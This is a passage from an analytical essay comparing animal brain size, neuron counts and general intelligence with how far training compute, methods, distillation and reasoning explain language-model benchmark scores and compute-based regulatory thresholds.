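A memory test on 421 primates from 41 species gives the brain-size result some independent support. An experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that species with heavier brains chose correctly more often. The effect was weak across all 41 species but strong among the 11 with at least ten animals tested. Larger-brained species also did better with no delay, when there was hardly anything to remember, so the test probably measures attention as well as memory. The pattern has exceptions even among primates, since *Group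 Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* found that brain size did not predict how well lemur species did on a social task.

### Bodies, childhoods and family trees

Large animals have large brains partly because they have more skin to feel with and more muscle to control. For decades biologists therefore used the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. The standard formula for the expected brain mass is 0.12 × (body mass)^0.667, with both masses in grams. An animal ten times as heavy as another needs a brain 4.6 times as heavy to have the same EQ.

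This correction is probably too strong. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes, although the apes are more flexible. *A farewell to EQ* estimates a better exponent from primate species in which males are much larger than females, assuming that the two sexes are about equally able. The exponent is about 0.27, so an animal ten times as heavy needs a brain only 1.9 times as heavy to be equally able. In a Grand Valley State University news release, Deaner similarly called a full correction for body size "almost certainly a mistake" but said that some correction is probably necessary. Men, for instance, have larger brains than women on average, but there is no consistent difference in IQ.

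The elephant is still a problem under the smaller correction for body size. A five-tonne African elephant weighs about 80 times as much as a person. If the primate exponent applied to elephants, it would need a brain 3.3 times as heavy as ours to be our equal, and its brain is that heavy.

Length of childhood is even harder to separate from brain size, and none of these experiments tests it on its own. In 2019 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported that, across more than 700 species of birds and mammals, the number of neurons (nerve cells) in the cortex predicts the age of sexual maturity better than body mass does. As with Cannell's six animals, large-brained species could therefore score better because of their larger brains or their longer childhoods.

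Broad skills may not always require a long childhood. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* tested eight hand-raised ravens on memory for places, quantities, causes and communication, using tasks adapted from a set for apes. By four months, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most tasks, except the spatial ones. Cannell counted a raven's learning time as about three years, but these birds reached nearly their full range of skills in roughly a tenth of that. Counting all the compute up to maturity may therefore greatly overstate how much a given breadth of skills requires.

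Related species also resemble one another, so 23 primates provide less information than 23 unrelated animals would. If one ancestor of the monkeys and apes happened to acquire both a big brain and good self-control, all its descendants would have both. MacLean and colleagues used a statistical method that gives less weight to agreement between close relatives, and brain volume still predicted the scores. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for ancestry because earlier work had found no effect of it, although MacLean and colleagues did find that related species scored alike.

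The tests favour animals with hands and good eyesight. Elephants rely heavily on smell, so their low score on the A-not-B test may have little to do with self-control. Like great apes and crows, parrots are good at waiting for better food, but they have trouble with the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the task itself is the problem.

### Counting neurons

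Brain mass is a poor guide to neural capacity when neurons differ in size. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague developed the isotropic fractionator to count neurons directly. Researchers dissolve a piece of brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count those in a few small samples.

In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues applied the method to one African elephant. Its brain held 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that carries out most perception and reasoning, held only 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex.

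The pilot whale had seemed a more serious counterexample. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) examined ten animals and estimated that the species has 37.2 billion cortical neurons. Cannell relied on this number when explaining why pilot whales are less able than people.

That explanation may not be needed. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, counted 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier study of the species had estimated 12.8 billion. They attribute the difference to the older method, in which researchers count cells in thin slices under a microscope and scale up. The earlier study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, while Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per whale.

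| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 g | 3.0 billion (predicted) |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

Mortensen and colleagues studied long-finned pilot whales whose brains averaged about 3,600 grams. The formula behind the prediction in the table gives about 3.5 billion neurons for a brain of that size, less than a tenth of the paper's estimate and about a fifth of the human number. On those figures the whale no longer has more capacity than a person, so it is no longer an exception to Cannell's ranking.

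This is still a prediction, because nobody has published a pilot whale count using the newer method, and the minke result comes from half of one brain. Herculano-Houzel, who helped to invent the method, has also long hypothesised that cortical neurons explain intelligence, so an independent count would be very useful. The new figure does have some support, because the two methods roughly agree on the number of non-neuronal cells in the minke cortex, which are far more common than neurons and so harder to undersample.

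Birds, by contrast, have small brains with many neurons. According to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and birds from the crow family have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. Birds from the crow family do about as well on the cylinder task as primates with much larger brains (Chappell, *Bird brains*, 2016). These findings are evidence that neuron number predicts ability better than brain mass does.

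AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compared birds with primates that have about the same number of neurons. It paired a macaw with a squirrel monkey, at a little over 3 billion neurons each, and a grey parrot with an owl monkey, at about 1.5 billion each. It then gave 83 people descriptions of how the four behave in the wild, without naming the species. The raters judged the pair with more neurons to be more intelligent, mostly because those animals use tools, and favoured neither birds nor primates. Four species and a panel of untrained raters are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the laboratory tests.

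There is some risk of choosing a measure because it gives the expected ranking. Elephants rank above humans by brain mass and total neurons, capuchins rank above chimpanzees by EQ, and humans rank first by cortical neurons. Cortical neurons are a reasonable choice because most cerebellar neurons have only a handful of synapses each, so they add little to Cannell's count of synaptic operations. But the choice would be more convincing if someone had made it before seeing the elephant data.

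### Bees

A honey bee has about a million neurons. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into a maze past a coloured sign and then pick the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then picked the matching arm even when the signs were black-and-white patterns they had never seen in training. Other bees transferred the rule from smells to colours. Both groups had learned something like the relation "same", and other bees learned "different".

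Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven built on this result in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009). They argue that categorising, counting small numbers and paying attention may each need very few neurons, and that most of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats existing circuits. The repeated circuits give an animal sharper senses and more memory, but seldom a new kind of ability. They point out that, by some counts of distinct behaviours, a honey bee has a larger repertoire than a moose. Such counts depend on how finely an observer divides behaviour, but a slight error in measuring the moose's brain could not explain why the animal with the smaller brain has the higher count.

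The bee example weakens claim 1 only slightly, because it shows that a small brain can perform one abstract task, while the claim is about overall ability. A rhesus monkey can learn many things that a bee can't. The example weakens claim 2 more. If Chittka and Niven are right, adding a kind of task can take very little extra compute, and a large brain uses most of its compute to do the same kinds of task better. In the notation of the first section, C(B, q) would rise slowly with breadth B and steeply with the standard q.

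### Is there a general ability in animals?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, called *g*.

Researchers usually find a general factor within an animal species too. They give each animal a set of different tasks and see whether the same individuals do well on all of them. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that a single factor typically accounts for about 40% of the variation. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) cites 38% to 43% in experiments on mice and similar results for most birds, although explaining the song sparrow results took two factors. It's less clear that the factor has the same cause in each species. A mouse might do well across tasks because it learns associations quickly, while a child might do well because she looks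 for rules.

One way to look for general ability in animals is to test whether species that do well at one thing also do well at others. Simon Reader and colleagues tallied published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and other behaviours in wild primates, and found in 2011 that the tallies were positively correlated across species. The tallies also correlated at 0.7 with laboratory scores. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* warns that such correlations could be spurious, because species also differ in boldness, dexterity, how long people have studied them and many other ways. It recommends looking for the same pattern within each species. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed evidence from both between and within species in 2017 and made a case for general intelligence in animals. AI Impacts, citing the same review, describes the evidence outside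 humans as small and somewhat conflicting.

Even a strong general factor wouldn't measure an individual's breadth, because it describes how scores vary across a population. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, gives an example of two agents that each average 0.8 on five tasks. The first scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the second scores a perfect 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. Most people would call the first more general, and with a pass mark of 0.7 it passes five tasks while the second passes four. With a pass mark of 0.9, the first passes none and the second still passes four.

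Animal studies almost never report scores in enough detail to draw such a curve for a species. They support the claim that species with more cortical neurons tend to have better average performance, at least among primates and among birds, but they provide much less evidence about how many kinds of task a species can do.

### Why large brains divide into areas

Claim 4 is that the general system that needs the least compute combines specialists. The biological argument for it starts with the number of connections between neurons. If every neuron in a group of n connects to every other, the group needs about n² links. A thousand neurons need about a million links, while 100,000 neurons need about 10 billion, which is 10,000 times as many.

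If the 100,000 neurons instead form 100 areas of 1,000, with full connection only inside each area, they need 100 × 1,000², or 100 million, links, plus a modest number between areas. Adding more areas of the same size increases the wiring in proportion to the number of neurons.

As brains gain neurons, it quickly becomes impossible to connect every neuron to every other. The roundworm's 302 neurons would need about 91,000 links for this, and it has roughly 10,000 synapses, enough in principle to connect about one pair in nine. The human cortex would need 2.7 × 10²⁰ links. Even if all of the brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses were in the cortex, each cortical neuron would have about 12,000 and could reach fewer than one in a million of the others.

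James Ringo argued in 1991 that as brains grow, each neuron connects directly to a smaller fraction of the others, so groups of neurons have to work more independently and become more specialised. In 2000 the neuroanatomist Jon Kaas added that long connections take up space and delay signals, which favours placing neurons that work together near each other. As Kaas expected, larger brains have more cortical areas. Small mammals such as shrews have about 20, while Matthew Glasser and colleagues mapped 180 in each half of the human cortex in 2016.

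That is a ninefold increase in areas for roughly a 1,600-fold increase in neurons, from about 10 million to 16 billion. The average human area therefore has far more neurons than a shrew's, and they can't all connect to one another either. Kaas thought large areas divide further into small repeated modules. Smaller brains are divided too. *Connectomes* describes a wiring map of the pigeon's forebrain with five main modules, joined by a few heavily connected hubs much as in mammals.

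The wiring argument is incomplete as support for claim 4. It shows that a large brain has to be sparsely connected, but a sparse network could still use all its neurons for every task, with signals crossing it in several steps. Compared with such a network, local areas shorten the wires. Cannell's measure counts signals at synapses, regardless of how far they have travelled. By that measure, two brains with equal numbers of synapses and equal firing rates would have the same compute whether or not they had local areas. Compact areas may well save space, energy and time without saving any compute.

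### Specialised areas and shared ones

The human brain has some specialised regions. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned people while they looked at pictures. In 12 of 15 people they found a patch on the underside of the brain that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Later studies found patches for places, bodies and thinking about other people's thoughts. A scan shows only that a patch is active, but injuries and electrical stimulation show that some of these patches affect perception. Damage near the face patch can leave a person unable to recognise relatives but still able to name objects. When doctors passed a weak current through the face patch in one patient, the faces in the room seemed to change shape while other things looked normal.

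Some human brain regions are also specialised for language. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found in 2011 that the areas active when people read sentences respond little to arithmetic, music or memory tasks. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose brain damage had left them unable to understand the grammar of sentences, but who could still do sums with brackets.

Some of this specialisation comes from learning. People who learn to read develop a patch of cortex that responds to written words, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a dedicated region to have evolved. Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and the monkeys did not develop face patches. These findings give some support to Cannell's view that the language areas are "just generic cortex". General-purpose tissue seems to divide into specialised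 regions when it has enough varied experience, although inherited wiring probably influences where each region appears.

But separate specialised regions can't account for the whole cortex. John Duncan and Adrian Owen noticed in 2000 that the same patches of the frontal lobes were active in studies of very different problems. Duncan later named these patches and matching ones further back in the brain the multiple-demand network. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher tested the idea in 2013 by scanning the same people as they did seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distracting words. Much of the network became more active in the harder version of each task. Averaging over many brains can make neighbouring specialised regions look like one shared region, so they checked each person's brain separately and still found the overlap.

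Evidence from the sizes of brain regions in other primates is similar. If memory for hidden food depended on one specialised region, the size of that region should predict scores better than the size of the whole brain does. Van Schaik and colleagues tested the cerebellum, the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, and the primary visual cortex. None was a clearly better predictor than the whole brain, though they had data on few species for the last two.

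Brain injuries give the clearest evidence that the shared network makes its own contribution to reasoning. In 2018, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with lasting brain damage. The more of the multiple-demand network a person had lost, the worse they did on unfamiliar reasoning problems. Damage to the language areas predicted how many words people could produce in a fixed time, but not their reasoning scores. In humans, then, general reasoning depends heavily on a network that many kinds of task share, and specialised regions supply it with information about faces, words and places.

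## How far training compute explains differences between language models

Language models are easier to compare with one another than ravens and honey bees are, because hundreds of models have answered the same test questions. For many of these models, the developer has also published the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to work out the training compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected such figures for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of a model's score comes from compute, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from one developer's private methods. Their main test is MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

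### The equation

A percentage score is awkward to predict because it can't go above 100. After a correction for lucky guesses, Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 73% has log-odds of 1, and a score of 27% has log-odds of −1. They then fit this equation:

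log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The period term depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and it rises if the field's methods improve. The developer term has a fixed value for each of ten major developers, such as Google and Meta, and for each of three groups of other developers. The remainder is the gap between a model's actual log-odds and the log-odds the other terms predict.

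Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer, which multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% gives one right answer for every wrong one, so ten times more compute raises its ratio to 2.2 and its score to 69%. Another factor of ten raises the score to 83%. For a model that starts at 90%, ten times more compute raises the score only to 95%.

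The figure has a wide margin of error, from about 0.4 to 1.2, and it seems to be lower for large models. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to 122 models from the major developers, split in half by compute. The slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper, where ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to only 61%.

### One third overall, most of it at the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. Developer and period together account for about 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. But Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models, the best of their time.

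The first figure is low partly because many of the models are modified versions of others. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models are based on 211 originals. A modified version usually has the same compute figure as its original, so compute can't explain any difference between their scores. Among the 122 models from major developers, the share that compute explains rises to 45%.

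The frontier figure comes from a separate calculation on just two models, the best of the first period and the best of the last. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The equation divides that rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |

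The study's compute figures for these two models differ by a factor of about 5,000, so compute has a very large effect on this comparison. The two results are compatible because compute explains more of the difference between models when their compute varies more. Similarly, age explains most of the height difference between a toddler and a teenager but little of the difference between pupils in one class.

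The frontier result is less secure than the overall one because it depends on the baseline from which compute is counted. The study attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. The published coefficients reproduce these shares if the baseline is near 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less compute than any leading model used. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, the shares would be about 52% and 81%.

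OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute either. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which is the largest training run Epoch has estimated. If the true number is a tenth of the outside estimate, compute contributed 2.1 to the rise instead of 2.9, which is still most of the rise.

When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such outside estimates, the best late model was DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, and compute was again the largest contributor. But they put its compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, instead of the 37 billion it uses on each token, would produce about this gap. With Epoch's figure and the same slope, compute would explain less than a third of the improvement from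 Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. Other mixtures of experts in the data may have the same problem, and correcting them would also change the slope.

### What better methods add

The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79. The improvement in shared methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, which is about 3.5 times a year. A developer using the shared methods of early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match one using those of late 2024.

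Differences between individual models are larger. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the major developers' models, even after allowing for developer and period. So a company can release two models in the same period that get the same score, one trained with a small fraction of the other's compute. Efficiency also varied by developer, with DeepSeek's models getting 2.3 times as much from their compute as small developers' models, and Microsoft's about 60 times as much.

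Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress in methods using a broader measure of ability, a single scale that combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

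To separate compute from methods, Ho and colleagues looked at models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Meta, for example, trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model used ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. In Epoch AI's data, the larger model scores 114 and the smaller one 98. Compute clearly matters when methods and data are held fixed, although the 34-billion model scores a point below the 13-billion one.

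Ho and colleagues used three such families to estimate the effect of compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimates differ so much between families that the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly smaller training runs match an earlier model's score. A commenter on the MIRI article replied that the result depends on a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which a successor can easily match with much less compute.

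Much of the progress in algorithms may itself depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most later refinements gave a small gain that was about the same at every scale.

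Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these trends to the large training runs of 2023. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers, and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it is trained on. Their own runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which they extrapolated, so the exact share is doubtful. But if they are broadly right, the gain from a method can depend on compute, and a developer with little compute would gain much less from the transformer than one with a lot.

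Better data is another large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The two models differ in data, later training, and design.

### Compute that the usual count misses

In May 2026 Epoch AI published training compute and index scores for many models side by side. Some of them are in this table, in order of release:

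| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute. Even if the speculative compute figures are off by a factor of several, ranking these models by compute alone would put them in the wrong order.

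Distillation may explain some differences between models that training compute does not, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of training on Claude's outputs. It estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

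Distillation also affects the Mertens study. The training compute of the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP over the period, a 50-fold drop. The later model is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting parts out of a larger network and training the rest to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 figure excludes the compute used to train that larger network. Microsoft's factor of 60 may have a similar explanation, because its Phi models learned largely from text written by other models.

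A second reason is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then improved post-training so much that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 150 on the index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5.

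Models trained in this way also write out long reasoning before they answer, which uses compute that training figures don't include. Two pairs of models give a rough idea of the combined effect of the extra training and the longer reasoning, though neither pair separates the two. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pre-trained network, and R1, the reasoning model, scores 140 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 133 for V3. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model in July 2025. The version that reasons at length scores 145, and the other scores 139.

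Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models used in answering. When they included the ten models, training compute still explained about a third of the overall variation, but less of the progress at the frontier.

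Measuring ability by task length gives a similar result. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. A model with ten times the training compute could typically do tasks five times as long, but release date predicted task length better than compute did. One reader pointed out that METR mainly tests the leading models at each date, which makes release date look like a better predictor than it would be across models of all sizes.

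Part of this problem depends only on which compute researchers count. Reinforcement learning is training, so its compute belongs in the total, and its share won't stay small if developers keep increasing it much faster than pre-training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the largest training runs to start growing again. The compute used for teacher models and for answering questions is harder to include because developers rarely publish it.

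### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators want to know which models deserve attention before anyone has tested them, and the EU uses two training compute thresholds for this. The European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

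A US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 now uses the same threshold.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when there is no model to test. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and to choose safety measures only after testing those models. They don't claim that compute measures risk well.

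Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted because the link between compute and risk changes too fast. Governments have not explained why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements that come from better data or from more computation when the model answers. Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold each year to the models being released, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

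Some of Hooker's evidence is about size rather than compute. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 on about four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. This is still a clear case of less compute producing a better model, and Llama 3 8B also scores higher on Epoch AI's index, at 116 to Falcon's 112.

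The newer data support Hooker on fixed thresholds. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the EU's 10²⁵ line, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are below it and score at least 20 points higher. The threshold selects only the weakest of the three models, so it is a poor guide to ability here. Heim and Koessler foresaw this drift and wanted regulators to update the thresholds, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower them. As training methods improve, a threshold has to be lower to catch equally capable models, but cheaper training also brings many small developers under rules meant for a few large ones, which is a reason to raise it.

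Reinforcement learning has also weakened Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute. They made it partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and never more than about 14%, in the language models they knew of. The AI Act's explanatory text counts later training as well, which suits reasoning models better.

Hooker's alternative is hard to apply before a model is trained, because most measures of performance are available only afterward. A regulator who wants advance notice has little information except compute, cost and the developer's plans. Using compute for that first notice, and adjusting the threshold over time, would meet most of Hooker's objections and keep the main advantage Heim and Koessler describe.

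### Predicting a score and predicting breadth

A score on MMLU-Pro or Epoch AI's index summarises answers to many questions, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in breadth. Such scores are still informative because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual tests in it.

Two models released on the same day in November 2023 show that compute can fail to predict breadth. Yi-34B was trained on general text, and DeepSeek Coder 33B was trained mostly on code. Their published sizes and token counts imply training compute of about 6 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively. Epoch AI gives Yi a score of 117 and DeepSeek Coder a score of 96, which is about the same as LLaMA-7B, a general model trained with a tenth of DeepSeek Coder's compute. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model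 can be very capable in its own field and still have a low score. Both models exceed the EU's 10²³ FLOP indicator for general-purpose models.

Leading models also differ in what they do best. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the overall index. Astra had the highest score yet in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

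Developers can improve a narrow skill with less compute than a broad one. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a test of difficult maths problems, the efficiency gap between models from the same developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had focused specifically on mathematics.

Distillation has the same effect, as results in *Keeping up with the GPTs* illustrate. A network with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 84% on the maths test MATH, where R1 scored 97%. On AIME, a harder maths competition, it scored 29% to R1's 80%, and on graduate-level science questions it scored 34% to R1's 72%. The small network seems nearly as able as R1 if judged by MATH alone, but on the other two tests it got less than half of R1's score.

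## Whether AI test scores reflect one general ability

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, much as people do. Several teams have looked for a general factor behind this pattern, and nearly all found one. It is less clear what the factor means, because the pattern could come from a single ability behind all the tests or from many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time.

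### How to find a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. For every pair of tests, a researcher calculates the correlation across models, which is 1 if the two tests separate the models in exactly the same way and 0 if their results are unrelated. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If it accounts for most of the variation in the table, one number per model summarizes all the scores well.

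When all pairs among k tests have the same correlation r, a short formula gives the first component's share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5, or 84%, of the variance in their standardized scores. The other four components explain 4% each.

Now suppose that training compute accounts for 80% of the variation in each of the five tests, and that factors specific to each test account for the other 20%. The tests share nothing except compute, and learning to code doesn't improve a model's knowledge of law. Every pair of tests still correlates at 0.8, and the first component still accounts for 84% of the total variation. Nobody could use the scores alone to distinguish this case from one in which a single ability produces the correlations.

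Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence in 1904 to explain why test scores correlate, and in 1916 Godfrey Thomson replied that scores would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this dispute to language models and gives further reasons why their scores would correlate. The models learn from much the same web text, and developers build each one to improve on the last and to do well on published tests.

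### How large the factor is

Epoch AI compared pairs of tests with at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Tests from the same category, such as two coding tests, correlated at 0.79, and tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, at 0.68. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test from another category nearly as well as its rank on a test from the same category.

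Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates these figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Tests can differ much more in how they rank models released within a few months of each other.

Estimates of the first component's share vary with the choice of tests and models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) had 96 entries with scores on all twelve of its tests, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, and the first component accounted for 79%. The average correlation between Zhu's tests was 0.79, for which the formula above gives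 a share of 81%, so the 79% figure adds almost nothing to the fact that the tests correlate strongly.

Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores, but the study covered only 19 models and five tests, all written exams on general knowledge, science, mathematics or writing short programs. In human test batteries, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%. The higher share for language models doesn't mean they are more general than people, because the models differ so much in size and date.

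Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest figure, with the first component explaining about half of the variation in scores. Its tests are more varied, including playing games, operating a computer and answering questions about videos. Most models had no scores on most of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an average of the scores of the five most similar models. The result depends partly on those estimates.

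Epoch AI's Capabilities Index goes further and assumes a single dimension from the start. Its method, from Ho and colleagues, predicts each score with this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The values of C, D and α are the ones that best fit the real scores. By mid-2026 the index combined 41 tests.

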